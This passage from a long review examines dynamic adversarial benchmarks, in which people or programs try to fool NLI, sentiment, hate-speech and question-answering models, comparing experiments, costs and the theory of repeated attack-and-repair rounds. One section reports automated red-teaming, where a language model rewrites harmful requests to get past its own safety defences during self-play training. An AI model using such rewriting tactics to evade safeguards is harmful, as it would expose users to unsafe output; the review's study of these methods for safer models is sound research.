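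The platform's fourth NLI round addressed criticism of the first three by having writers face models of two different designs and by drawing passages from a wider range of Wikipedia articles. Kiela and colleagues list 170,294 NLI examples in total, only about 1,000 more than the original three rounds had produced. The verified fooling rate they give, 33.24%, cannot describe the whole collection, because the rate over the first three rounds was 9.52%. It presumably describes the fourth round alone. If so, attackers did about four times as well as in round 3, despite facing a supposedly tougher target. The new website and its users may be the reason, so the figure is grounds for not reading fooling rates from different rounds as one continuous record of progress.

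Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00 per example to write and check, compared with about $0.50 for SNLI's checked examples and $0.64 for MultiNLI's. Kiela and colleagues expect the cost to rise in later rounds, because fooling a better model takes more attempts. They argue that a test may still be a bargain if it stays useful for longer. At twice the price of SNLI, it would have to stay useful for about twice as long to be equally good value, and whoever runs the next round has to pay again.

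### Reviews and emoji

A round can use existing sentences instead of newly written ones. In round 1 of the sentiment dataset *DynaSent* (Potts, Wu and colleagues, 2020), a program searched eight million Yelp reviews for sentences likely to have fooled a RoBERTa model. Half of the selected sentences were ones that the model labelled positive in one-star reviews or negative in five-star reviews. Five people then labelled each sentence as positive, negative, neutral or mixed. In 47% of cases, the model disagreed with a clear majority for positive, negative or neutral.

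In round 2, workers on Dynabench wrote sentences to try to fool a model retrained on the round 1 sentences. Their success rate was about 19%. The fall is weak evidence that the repair worked, because round 1 searched a huge archive for likely errors, while round 2 asked people to invent them. Some workers also misunderstood the task, and many wrote sentences of mixed sentiment, a label the model could not give.

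Potts and colleagues collected sentences from workers in two ways. Workers who started from a blank box soon found a formula, such as "They said it would be great, but they were wrong", and used it in dozens of examples. Those who edited a real review sentence wrote longer sentences with a more varied vocabulary. The researchers stopped using the blank box and kept the sentences written in it out of the test set.

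They also built their test sets differently from Adversarial NLI's, which contain only examples the target got wrong. They chose a balanced set on which the target performed exactly at chance, getting about a third of the examples right. This keeps some examples the target can handle and makes scores easier to interpret, because the target starts from chance rather than zero. The test is still biased against the target. On the round 2 test, the original model scored 56.8 and its retrained successor scored 33.3, because the successor was the target in that round.

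On outside data, the retrained sentiment model scored slightly higher on one test of film reviews (72.7 against 72.2) but lower on Yelp reviews (73.1 against 79.7) and Amazon reviews (72.5 against 76.6). The researchers had also cut the Yelp and Amazon training data by more than four-fifths, so the adversarial sentences may not be responsible for the drops. They suspect that the datasets use the neutral label differently, since neutral star ratings often cover mixed opinions. A new round can change the definition of the task as well as its difficulty, and a model that follows the new definition will then score lower on the old tests.

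The emoji extension of the English hate-speech project also ran on Dynabench. Kirk and colleagues followed the advice about old rounds by choosing each new target model on a score that gave half its weight to the latest round and half to all the earlier ones combined. They also wrote *HatemojiCheck*, a separate test of 3,930 short statements. Accuracy on it rose from 77.9% to 87.9% after the first repair, and was 86.7% and 87.1% after the next two. The fooling rate jumped when writers first had to include emoji, and this matters more for benchmarks because a change of subject was enough to make the test hard again.

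### How long the moving target kept moving

In 2020, Adversarial NLI seemed likely to stay difficult. Kiela and colleagues note that GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, performed barely above chance on it when given only a few examples. But by late 2021, Phang and colleagues found that the largest DeBERTa models beat chance on rounds 2 and 3 without training on any adversarial data. The hate-speech rounds have since become much easier too, as GPT-6 Sol's score showed in 2026.

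None of this refutes the original proposal to replace the test when models solved it. Potts and colleagues estimated human performance at an F1 of 88 on their first round and 90 on their second, and promised to use any models that reached such scores to collect a second version. But keeping that promise requires someone to run the collection, a working website and money to pay writers.

To widen access, Facebook announced in September 2021 that researchers could set up their own tasks on Dynabench free of charge (Facebook AI, 2021). Dynabench later passed to MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for tests of computing hardware. By the time MLCommons formed a working group to develop it, the platform had more than 1,800 registered users and over 500,000 contributed examples. The group also planned to use it for competitions on dataset quality, which do not require anyone to attack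 a model.

The group's later page, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML*, still presents dynamic adversarial collection as an alternative to fixed tests that soon become too easy for models. Its aims include three new tasks a year and a sustainable way to fund the research. The funding aim points to a weakness in the idea of a benchmark that never saturates. The method can always produce another round, but someone has to fund each one, and researchers get more credit for creating a new dataset than for extending an old one.

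*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) took the opposite approach, a single attack on a mixed group of models with no repair and no promise of further rounds. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the company Scale AI asked specialists for very difficult questions, tried them on several leading models, and sent a question to expert review only if the models did badly on it. Leading models scored below 10% when the exam launched in January 2025. In November 2025, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro.

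The low launch scores were partly a product of the screening, as RoBERTa's were on rounds 2 and 3. Gemini 3 Pro had played no part in the screening, so some of the rise would be expected even from a model that was different but no better. But the questions stayed the same, so the two scores could be compared. If the organisers had replaced the questions with ones that defeated Gemini 3 Pro, its score would have dropped back towards zero and the record of progress would have started again. Kiela and colleagues reply that machine translation researchers have worked this way for years, using new test sets at each contest and not comparing scores between contests. That works well for finding the best system of the year, but measuring how much better it is than the last one requires running both on the same test.

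## Testing whether repeated rounds are worth their cost

Adversarial NLI and the hate-speech projects cannot show what repetition contributed, because other things also changed between rounds. Isolating its effect requires an experiment in which groups of writers work from the same passages and differ only in whether they face a model and whether anyone repairs it. Two such experiments seem to contradict each other. In one, adversarial data from a single round usually made models worse on ordinary questions, while in the other, adversarial data gave better results after 20 rounds.

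### One round, with writers assigned at random

Kaushik and colleagues studied question answering, in which a model reads a passage and picks out the words that answer a question. They showed writers the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles and asked for five questions on each. They randomly assigned each writer to try to fool BERT, try to fool ELECTRA (a slightly stronger model), or write without a model. All writers earned 75 cents for five questions, and those trying to fool a model earned another 15 cents for each question it got wrong. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000, including pilots. Of the 984 workers who took part, 741 wrote questions.

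The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, which differed only in how people had written the questions. If two of an attacker's five questions about a passage fooled BERT, those two went into the first set, two picked at random from the five went into the second, and two picked at random from the standard questions about the same passage went into the third. The second set measures the effect of trying to fool a model, whether or not the attempt works. The attack on ELECTRA produced three more sets, with about 14,600 questions each.

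The table shows how RoBERTa, a model that nobody in this study attacked, scored after training on each set. Each score is the percentage of the model's answers that exactly match the correct ones, averaged here over the individual tests. The adversarial tests come from *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020). The outside datasets come from a 2019 contest and cover subjects from trivia to biomedical research.

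| RoBERTa's training questions | Three adversarial tests | Twelve outside datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Random sample of attempts on BERT | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| Standard, same passages | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| Fooled ELECTRA | 30.2 | 43.4 |
| Random sample of attempts on ELECTRA | 30.6 | 45.0 |
| Standard, same passages | 25.1 | 45.6 |

Adversarial questions raised scores on adversarial tests by five to nine points and lowered them on the outside datasets. Most of the drop came from keeping only the successful attacks. In the BERT experiment, the successful attacks lowered RoBERTa's score on the outside datasets by 5.9 points, while the random sample of attempts lowered it by 1.3.

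One large exception to that average is DROP, a dataset of questions that often need arithmetic or comparison. RoBERTa scored 24.4 on it when trained on standard questions and 38.1 when trained on the sample of attempts to fool BERT. But DROP's writers also had to write questions that a model got wrong, so it is hardly an ordinary test. Without DROP, the sample's average deficit doubles to 2.6 points.

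The results were worse for BERT, the model that the attackers had fooled. After training on the examples that fooled it, BERT scored lower on all 12 outside datasets than the version trained on standard data, by more than ten points on seven of them. It also showed no clear gain on the adversarial tests, averaging 16.9 against 17.7 for the standard version, although its scores varied a lot between training runs.

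A builder would normally add the attacks to existing data instead of training on them alone. Kaushik and colleagues tried this with the 23,100 questions on which they had trained the target models. RoBERTa averaged 46.6 on the outside datasets when trained on the original questions alone. Adding the questions that had fooled BERT lowered this to 42.2, while adding the sample of attempts raised it to 47.0 and adding standard questions raised it to 47.7. For ordinary use, then, repairing the model with only the successful attacks was worse than not repairing it, and drawing on everything the attackers wrote made little difference.

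The attackers had probably skewed the data. In the development set of questions that fooled BERT, 50 began with "when" and 159 with "who", compared with 148 and 220 in the standard set. BERT seems to have been good at dates and names, so attackers who wanted the bonus had reason to avoid asking about them, and a model trained on the resulting data was trained on fewer such questions.

Label errors may also be part of the explanation. The researchers had other workers check only about a fifth of the questions, and a badly written question is more likely to fool a model than a clear one. One published example that fooled BERT is "What is Lothal and its ancient location?", which combines two questions when the model can give only one answer. The successful set presumably contains more such questions than the other two, so some of its poor performance may be due to weak checking rather than the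 adversarial method.

### A second comparison with the opposite result

*Models in the Loop* mainly tested a program that suggests questions to writers, but it also randomly assigned crowd workers to standard or adversarial writing without that program. The researchers collected 2,000 checked training questions of each kind. On the same contest's datasets, a model trained on the adversarial questions scored 58.8, compared with 52.0 for one trained on the standard questions. (These scores are F1, which for question answering measures how many words the model's answer shares with the right one.) On SQuAD, an older dataset of ordinary questions about Wikipedia, the model trained on adversarial questions scored slightly lower, at 85.0 against 85.7.

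Several differences might account for this. The target in *Models in the Loop* had already been trained on adversarial questions and was very hard to fool, with a verified fooling rate of 1.86%. Nearly all the "adversarial" training questions were therefore failed attacks, which fits Kaushik and colleagues' finding that attempts are better training material than successes. Three other workers checked each question. The passages were also longer, which leaves more room for difficult but fair questions.

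The amount of data is another possible explanation, but it is hard to reconcile with the 20-round experiment. *Models in the Loop* cites evidence that adversarial questions help most when there are few of them, whereas in the 20-round experiment standard data was better at first and adversarial data was better only later.

### Single rounds against three targets of rising strength

One argument for repair is that a better target forces attackers to write better examples. Bartolo and colleagues tested something close to this by running separate attacks on three models trained on SQuAD: BiDAF (an older network), BERT and RoBERTa. Writers had to keep trying until the model answered a question incorrectly, and the researchers kept only these successful questions, 12,000 per model.

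Writers beat BiDAF on 59.4% of attempts, BERT on 47.1% and RoBERTa on 44.0%. The questions also became harder for people. Other workers could answer 88% of those written against BiDAF and 83% of those written against RoBERTa.

The researchers then trained new models on 10,000 questions from each attack, or on 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages. These are RoBERTa's F1 scores:

| Training questions | SQuAD | Natural Questions | Attacks on BiDAF | Attacks on BERT | Attacks on RoBERTa |
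|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 62.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| Attacks on BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Attacks on BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| Attacks on RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

The weakest target, BiDAF, produced the most useful training set in every column except the last, where it was 1.1 points behind. On Natural Questions, whose questions were not written to fool a model, training on the attacks on BiDAF gave a better score than training on SQuAD's questions. Bartolo and colleagues tuned their training separately for Natural Questions, which may have made the transfer look better than it would be in practice. As the target got stronger, the scores on both ordinary datasets fell, possibly because a strong model already handles most ordinary questions, so writers have to move further away from them to fool it.

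This is evidence against the idea that a stronger target always yields better data, but it isn't a test of repeated repair, because the three models had different designs and no attack built on the one before. The drawback also disappeared once the researchers added all of SQuAD's training data. RoBERTa then scored between 86.5 and 86.7 on SQuAD with any of the three attack sets, slightly above its 86.3 without them. On the attacks on RoBERTa, scores now rose with the strength of the target used to collect the training attacks, from 42.4 to 43.7 to 45.9.

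Bartolo and colleagues also ran a check that anyone measuring a repair should run. They retrained each target model on the same data with a different random starting point. BERT's test questions were chosen because the original model had answered them all incorrectly, but the retrained copies got about 19% exactly right. So a repaired model that solves a fifth of the failures people found in its predecessor may have learned nothing from the repair.

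### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Wallace and colleagues kept the task small so that they could run many rounds. They chose ten paragraphs from old books, on subjects such as Michael Faraday's childhood, yellow fever and a crooked baseball-team owner. In each round, crowd workers wrote 550 statements per method, spread evenly over the passages. Each statement was labeled either "entailed" or "not entailed". A round took about a day.

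The researchers ran standard, static and dynamic collection side by side. Static attackers faced the same RoBERTa model for all 20 rounds. Dynamic attackers started with that model, but the researchers retrained theirs after each round on everything the group had written so far.

The passage about Michael Faraday mentions that his father was the third of ten children. In round 20, a dynamic attacker wrote that "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", which is true and fooled the model. A standard writer in the same round wrote that his mother was named Margaret, which the passage states almost outright.

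For the test, three of the researchers wrote 680 statements about the same passages and five outside experts wrote 320, all without a model. Fifteen crowd workers labelled each statement, and the researchers removed 21 for which nine or fewer workers chose the intended label, leaving 979. In a fresh round of labelling, individual workers were right 93.2% of the time.

After each of the first four rounds, the model trained on standard statements was the most accurate, but by round 20 the order had reversed. The model trained on dynamic data was then 84.4% accurate and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on standard data, which implies that the standard model was about 79% accurate. Repeated attack and repair had therefore closed a little over a third of the gap between the standard model and people. The accuracy of the model trained on static data was between those of the dynamic and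 standard models. The difference between dynamic and static was significant at p < 0.05, meaning that a difference at least that large would arise by chance less than one time in 20 if the two were equally good. The difference between static and standard was also significant at p < 0.05, and the difference between dynamic and standard was significant at p < 0.01.

Those probabilities account for chance in which test statements were chosen, but not in which writers were. Wallace and colleagues ran each method once, with a little over 100 workers, and some workers are much better at the task than others. A second run with new people could give a larger or smaller gap.

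The test may favour adversarial data. It was designed to be challenging and drew loosely on the kinds of reasoning that Williams and colleagues had identified in Adversarial NLI's verified failures. A test of plainer statements might have shown less benefit. The three methods ranked in the same order on a second test that pooled held-out statements from all of them, but two-thirds of that pool was adversarial.

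### How much of the benefit came from repair

Wallace and colleagues also trained ALBERT, a newer model that no writer had attacked, on all 20 rounds of data. Its accuracy on the expert test was 69.1% before this training, 83.1% after training on the standard data, 84.6% after the static data and 85.8% after the dynamic data. Attacking a model added 1.5 points, and repairing it between rounds added another 1.2, or about a dozen of the 979 test statements. ALBERT made 16% fewer errors with dynamic data than with standard data, compared with 26% fewer for RoBERTa, so some of the benefit of dynamic collection was apparently specific to the kind of model attacked.

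Training on statements about these passages, collected by any method, gave by far the largest gain, 14 points. None of that gain carried over to other texts. On HANS and on a part of MultiNLI drawn from unfamiliar sources, the models from all three methods scored about the same as one another and as the starting model. Standard data failed to help there too, so this isn't evidence against repeated rounds in particular. Statements about ten paragraphs may be too narrow to improve a model's general grasp of inference, however people collect them.

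The statements show more clearly what the repairs changed. Wallace and colleagues cut the datasets to the same size and compared them. The two rows marked as calculated come from the overall balance of labels.

| | Standard | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different two-word sequences | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other statement | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
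| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy of a model that sees only the statement | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Accuracy of always guessing "not entailed" (calculated) | 58.5% | 56.3% | 54.6% |
| Entailed, among statements that reuse over 90% of their words from the passage | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |
| Entailed, among all statements (calculated) | 41.5% | 43.7% | 45.4% |

The similarity row supports the argument that repair pushes attackers towards new kinds of example. Dynamic attackers' statements were the least alike, while static attackers' statements resembled one another slightly more than those of people with no model to beat. The dynamic attackers' sentences also became more complex in structure over the rounds while the other two groups' stayed much the same, which is hard to explain without the repairs.

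The evidence on shortcuts is mixed. A model that never saw the passage guessed the label of 75.4% of the standard statements and 69.7% of the dynamic ones, but the dynamic labels were also more evenly balanced, which makes them harder to guess. The model beat a baseline of always guessing "not entailed" by about 17 points on the standard data, 13 on the static and 15 on the dynamic, so repeated repair did not reduce this shortcut further. The word-overlap shortcut almost disappeared, however. Statements that copied the passage's words were 13 points more likely than average to be entailed in the standard data, but only two points more likely in the dynamic data.

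### What an adversarial example costs

The time and money needed depend mostly on which questions the organiser agrees to keep. In *Models in the Loop*, writers could submit questions that failed to fool the model, and the median question took 61.5 seconds, only 7.5% longer than the 57.2 seconds for standard writing. Bartolo and colleagues accepted only questions that fooled the model, and paid $2 for up to five. Including training and checking, their 36,000 questions cost about $27,000, or 75 cents each.

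In Kaushik and colleagues' study, attackers wrote about 50,000 questions for BERT, and about 13,600 successful ones ended up in the final sets. If those were all the successes, each cost roughly 70 cents in base pay and bonuses, nearly five times the 15 cents paid for a standard question. Models trained on the successful questions also performed worst on the outside datasets.

Wallace and colleagues kept every statement that passed the label check, whether or not it had fooled the model. They estimate that an adversarial statement cost about twice as much as a standard one.

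For $4,400, a team can buy eight rounds' worth of standard statements (4,400) or four rounds of dynamic ones (2,200). Standard data was still ahead after four rounds of each, so the standard statements are the better purchase unless another four rounds of them would have made the model worse. The same holds for any smaller budget.

A budget of $11,000 would pay for either 20 rounds of standard statements or ten rounds of dynamic ones. Accuracy rose quickly with standard data and then levelled off, which means that much of the second $5,500 spent on it would bring little improvement. Wallace and colleagues judge that a small number of adversarial examples is more cost-effective than a large number of standard ones, and that seems plausible at this budget. A budget of $22,000 would pay for all 20 dynamic rounds or 40 standard rounds, but the experiment did not test that many standard rounds.

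Two things could shift these figures. The label check removed a larger share of the dynamic statements than of the standard ones, so if the twofold estimate applies to statements as written, a usable dynamic statement costs about 2.2 times as much as a usable standard one. The team also has to pay someone to retrain and redeploy the model between rounds, and wait while that happens. Static collection avoids that delay, because thousands of people can attack a fixed model in the same week. On ALBERT, static collection provided more than half of the combined benefit of attacking and repairing.

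### How far the two experiments conflict

The contrast between the two results is consistent with Wallace and colleagues' argument that a single round is too few, but the studies differ in much more than the number of rounds.

| | Kaushik and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Question answering | NLI with two labels |
| Rounds | 1 | 20 |
| Training examples per passage (calculated) | about 3 | about 700 |
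| Label checks | about a fifth of questions | every statement |
| Main independent test | 12 datasets on other texts | expert statements on the same 10 passages |

The last row matters most. Kaushik and colleagues found that adversarial training mostly doesn't help on new kinds of text. Wallace and colleagues also found no advantage for dynamic data on other texts but, unlike in the first study, the narrower training did no visible harm.

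Both studies also found that standard writing worked better with small amounts of data. Repetition may not be what changed the result in the longer experiment. The static attackers never faced a repaired model, yet by round 20 their data had also overtaken the standard data. More attacks on the same model were enough to produce this change, at least when all of them concerned the same ten passages. Difficult and varied statements may confuse a model when it has few of them and help once it has many. If so, Kaushik and colleagues might have seen a better result from one much larger round.

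The 20-round experiment is also limited as a guide to how many rounds to run. It compared a model that the researchers repaired between consecutive rounds with one that they never repaired, and did not test a model repaired only once or three times. The measured benefit of repair could have come mostly from the first few retrainings, as it did with the hate-speech detectors, or it could have built up steadily.

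An experiment to settle the matter would combine the strengths of both. It would use thousands of passages, check every label, and have separate groups of writers attack a model that the builder never repairs, repairs once, or repairs many times. It would then test the resulting models on other people's datasets. This would probably be expensive, since one round cost Kaushik and colleagues $50,000.

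### Cheaper experiments with automated attackers

Programs can attack for many rounds without being paid, so newer experiments can compare fixed and adaptive attacks on large language models. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of Qwen2.5, a 14-billion-parameter model. One was trained to resist a fixed collection of harmful requests. During its training, the other also played the attacker and rewrote requests to get past its own current defences. Both versions also received some ordinary conversational training.

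On one outside set of disguised harmful requests, the first version gave a harmful answer 50.5% of the time and the second 37.2%. On another set, the rates were nearly the same (10.4% and 10.6%). Averaged over the safety tests, the adaptive version did about 17% better. It was also slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests written to look suspicious, complying with 96.9% of them instead of 98.8%.

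Unlike the 20-round experiment, this one showed a benefit on tests that neither version had trained for. But the fixed version learned from a ready-made list of attacks, so it is closer to a single repair than to static collection. Self-play also gave the model about 50% more training samples, and some of the improvement may come from the extra data.

In a comparison closer to static collection, Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, and the attacker ended up using a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. When the defender adapted, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. This difference is far larger than the one between human writers in static and dynamic collection. People vary their sentences somewhat whatever they face, whereas a program rewarded for one tactic has nothing in its training that pushes it to try another. The case for repairing the target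 between attacks may therefore be stronger when the attackers are programs.

Experiments on software tests show why a comparison of repeated rounds with a single round should hold the starting point fixed, although they retrain no model. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) examines a loop in which an AI critic repeatedly looks for gaps in a set of tests, and measures how many deliberately planted bugs the tests catch. In the first experiment, the loop caught every bug that tests written in one go caught, plus 105 more. But each method started from its own first draft, so a better draft could explain part of the difference. The second experiment measured what the loop added to a single fixed draft. On average, the loop caught 78% of the bugs that the draft had missed, and it made some improvement in 19 of 20 runs.

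Wallace and colleagues could also have used one shared first round for their static and dynamic methods. In round 1, both groups of attackers faced the same model and had the same task, but different people wrote two separate sets of 550 statements. Sharing one set would have saved the cost of collecting the other and removed one source of chance differences between the methods.

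## Deciding when to stop: what theory says about further rounds

The 20-round experiment could not show when further repair stopped helping. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) analyze mathematically what repeated attack and repair can guarantee if builders and attackers both do their jobs well. They prove that three rounds can cut errors sharply, but that in the worst case any number of further rounds adds little. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a summary from Hardt's department at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes this as progress that "can stall after a few iterations".

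### An idealised cycle

Let *D* be the distribution of all cases of interest. For the insult filter, *D* covers every message that might appear on the forum, weighted by how common it is. Whatever data the builder trains the new model on, the model gets at most a small share ε (epsilon) of it wrong. Attackers then find every case in *D* that the model gets wrong.

Each new model's training mix gives equal weight to the original data and to each earlier model's failures. The second model trains half on the original data and half on the first model's failures, and the third trains one third on the original data and one third on the failures of each earlier model.

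Attackers may still be useful to a builder who can already reach an error of ε, because the remaining errors might be the ones that matter. For example, a filter that is 95% accurate could still miss every veiled insult.

If training were perfect (ε = 0), each model would be right on every message that any earlier model got wrong, so no two models would share an error. A majority vote of any three would then always be correct, because at most one of them could be wrong on any given message.

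### Why a vote of three models helps

When ε is above zero, a model may repeat some earlier errors. A majority vote of three models fails only where at least two of them are wrong, so Shirali and colleagues add up the errors shared by each pair. They assume that the starting data match *D* and that a perfect classifier exists.

- **Models 1 and 2.** Model 1 is wrong on at most ε of all cases. Model 2's error on its mix is the average of its error on the original data and its error on model 1's failures. That average is at most ε, so neither part can exceed 2ε. Model 2 therefore repeats at most 2ε of model 1's failures, and the two err together on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of cases.
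- **Models 1 and 3.** Model 3's mix has three parts, so its error on any one of them is at most 3ε. It shares at most ε × 3ε = 3ε² with model 1.
- **Models 2 and 3.** Model 2 may be wrong on up to 2ε of all cases, and model 3 may repeat 3ε of those errors, which gives 2ε × 3ε = 6ε².

The total is 11ε², but this bound is loose because the overlaps cannot all reach their limits at once. If model 2 uses its allowance to repeat old errors, it can make fewer new ones for model 3 to repeat. In the worst case, model 2 makes only new errors and model 3 repeats as many of them as it can, which gives 6ε².

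| Error of one model (ε) | Published bound for the vote (11ε²) | Tighter bound (6ε², calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 6% |
| 5% | 2.75% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.06% |

The published bound does not guarantee any gain over a single model at 10%, but at 1% it guarantees that the vote removes about nine-tenths of the errors.

If the starting data differ from *D*, the bound rises by 8ε times the distance between them. Shirali and colleagues define this distance as the most that two classifiers' rate of disagreement can change from one distribution to the other. With ε at 5% and a distance of 10%, the bound rises from 2.75% to 6.75%, which is still below the 15% of cases that a single model could get wrong.

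### How a blind spot can survive every round

The negative result is that a vote may still be wrong on ε²/8 of cases after any number of rounds. Suppose the forum has only 800 possible messages, all equally common, and ε is 10%. The first model gets 20 of them wrong, including the insult about doorknobs. That is 2.5%, well within the 10% allowed. The attackers find all 20, and the builder adds them to the training mix.

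The second model learns 19 of the first model's 20 failures but misses the doorknob insult again, along with 19 messages that the first model had handled. Its error is 2.5% on the original data and 5% on those failures, an average of 3.75%. Later models can follow the same pattern, each missing the doorknob insult and 19 new messages. The attackers report the insult every time, but it is only one failure in 20, so a model can ignore it and stay within the 10% limit.

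After 20 models, old failures can return as well. The mix now has 21 equal parts, and the first model's failures make up less than 5% of it. An exact copy of the first model would get all of that part wrong, plus 5% of the other failures and 2.5% of the original data. Its total error would be about 9.4%, so it would again count as successfully trained. Shirali and colleagues compare this to forgetting. The builder has kept all the old examples, but each batch now has too little weight to prevent the old errors.

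Every model misses the doorknob insult, so any vote among them misses it too, however the models are weighted. When ε is 10%, ε²/8 is one message in 800. Shirali and colleagues prove that such a sequence can occur with any weighting of the batches, provided the models are flexible enough to learn many different patterns of error.

Three rounds are called optimal because the upper and lower bounds on the vote's error both shrink in proportion to ε². But the upper bound is 88 times the lower one. With ε at 5%, neither theorem rules out a fall in error from 2.75% after three rounds to about 0.03% after many more, which would matter to a builder.

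### Getting past the limit

In the example, the builder could give extra weight to a message that fools model after model. Shirali and colleagues analyse a systematic version of this, closely related to the standard technique of boosting. After *t* updates, the combined model's error is at most exp(−(1 − 2ε)²*t*/2), which shrinks towards zero as *t* grows. With ε at 10%, this bound falls below 0.2% after 20 updates. However, the builder would have to reweight every case in *D*, including messages no attacker has written, so Shirali and colleagues consider the method impractical.

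Dinan and colleagues require a message to fool both the original model and the latest one, which would avoid this particular problem with less effort. In the 800-message example, only the doorknob insult fools both of the first two models, so it would make up the entire second batch of failures. If the third model missed it, that model would misclassify one-third of its training mix. Other bad sequences might still be possible under this rule, but the example shows that attackers can sometimes help more by reporting only selected failures than by reporting every one.

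Shirali and colleagues' main alternative uses two levels of majority voting. The builder trains three models as before and combines them by majority vote, and attackers then look for failures of the combined vote. The builder adds those failures to the starting data and trains a second group of three models on the result. For a third group, the builder adds the failures of both groups' votes to the starting data. The final classifier takes a majority of the three groups' votes.

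When the starting data match *D*, this classifier errs on at most 543ε³ of cases. In the worst case it errs on at least ε³/2. Because the constant 543 is so large, the nested bound is lower than the published bound for a simple vote only when ε is below about 2%. At 1%, the nested bound is 0.054%, about half that of the simple vote. At 5%, it is 6.8%, which is worse than the bound for a single model.

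This would be hard to organise because it takes nine models and eight attacks in a fixed order. The groups cannot work at the same time because separate attackers might return the same failures. When attackers face a vote of three models, the website has to run all three on every message. A third level of nesting would need 27 models, more than the number of rounds in any project Shirali and colleagues knew of.

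### Mislabelled cases can take over the training data

Everything so far assumes that each case has a right answer and that the attackers know it. Shirali and colleagues also consider a share δ of cases whose labels are random. In practice, these might be remarks that annotators label almost at random. No model can do better than chance on these cases, so attackers can always find apparent failures among them.

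Suppose that 10% of messages have random labels and ε is 1%. The first model gets half of the random cases wrong, which is 5% of all messages, and its errors on ordinary messages add at most another 1%. At least five in six of the failures that attackers collect are therefore randomly labelled messages. Since half of the next mix consists of failures, the share of randomly labelled messages rises from 10% to at least 47% after one round.

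The guaranteed share falls over later rounds, but it stays above a fixed level for a number of rounds proportional to δ/ε. A model trained on such a mix may do unexpectedly badly on ordinary messages. This problem grows as the model improves, as does the problem of attackers' labelling errors.

Checking labels reduces the problem but may not solve it. If checkers removed four-fifths of the noisy failures in this example and kept every real one, at least half of the remaining failures would still be noise. But these figures are pessimistic, because people who disagree about a label rarely split evenly. If 70% of people consider a remark insulting, a model can learn the majority view.

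*Sorting from Counterexamples* (2026) examines how false reports slow learning in a simpler problem. A learner tries to discover a hidden ranking of *n* items. Each round, it proposes a ranking and receives a pair that it has supposedly put in the wrong order. If up to *k* of these reports may be false, the expected number of rounds in the worst case grows at least in proportion to *n* × *k*, so *k* false reports can waste far more than *k* rounds.

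### Simulations on images and sentences

A worst-case proof doesn't show how often bad sequences occur, so Shirali and colleagues simulated the cycle. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes, and 50,000 examples from SNLI. A program replaced the attackers, since it could find every failure by comparing the model's answers with the known labels. They also trained one model on each dataset and kept only the examples it got right, so that a perfect classifier was sure to exist.

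The cycle ran 100 times on the images and 50 times on the sentences, with different random starting points for the new models. On both datasets, the vote's average error stayed above zero even after many rounds.

In Shirali and colleagues' experiments, the vote's error in an early round was only weakly correlated with its error much later. The correlation was 0.18 between rounds 4 and 25 on the images, and −0.27 between round 6 and the end on the sentences. Neither was statistically significant. These results cast doubt on the paper's conclusion that good runs stay good and bad runs stay bad, which was based on the spread between runs hardly changing from round to round.

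A run's early resemblance to the worst case was a better predictor of its final error. The researchers measured how many of the examples that two models in a run both got wrong were also misclassified by the vote. This overlap correlated with the final error at 0.46 on the images and 0.68 on the sentences, so shared blind spots do seem to arise without anyone designing them. But the models were tiny by modern standards, and the researchers measured error on the same examples they used for training, so the simulations don't show how further rounds affect performance on new text.

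### What applies to real projects

The guarantee applies to a vote, but most projects release their latest model, for which the same reasoning gives a guarantee that weakens with every round. The original data make up only 1/*t* of the *t*-th model's training mix, so that model could be wrong on up to *t*ε of all cases. With ε at 5%, the third model could be wrong on up to 15%. Builders can avoid this by giving the original data more weight, but that leaves less weight for the cases earlier models got wrong.

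A vote would be easy to try because the earlier models already exist, although running three models on every message takes more compute. The comparison should include a vote of three models that never faced attackers, because some of the benefit of voting may not depend on attacks. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, prove that if models fit their training data perfectly, a vote of three trained on separate ordinary samples is as good as any learning method, up to a constant factor. Their proof also works by limiting how often two models err together. The constant in their bound is ten million, so the bound is too loose to give a useful prediction for a particular dataset.

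Shirali and colleagues also hold ε fixed and ignore the size of the dataset. In practice, more data or a better model lowers ε, and halving ε cuts both bounds for the simple vote to a quarter of their value. A builder who has finished three rounds might therefore gain more from a better model than from a fourth round.

These differences explain why the gains over 20 real rounds do not refute the theory. Each round added hundreds of new statements, so the model had more training data as well as newer attacks. Wallace and colleagues tested the latest model, not a vote, and it was still wrong on 15.6% of the expert test. Even if ε were that high, the theoretical minimum error for a vote would be only about 0.3%. The theorem also shows only that a bad sequence is possible. For the same reason, Shirali and colleagues overstate their results when they call them a causal explanation for bottlenecks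 in earlier projects. A project may stall because its attackers are tired, its labels are poor or its model is too weak.

### Theories in which corrected errors never return

The stall depends on training that can ignore a small part of its data. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that takes every example into account. The learner proposes a rule from a finite list, receives one correctly labelled counterexample, and permanently discards every rule that gets this example wrong.

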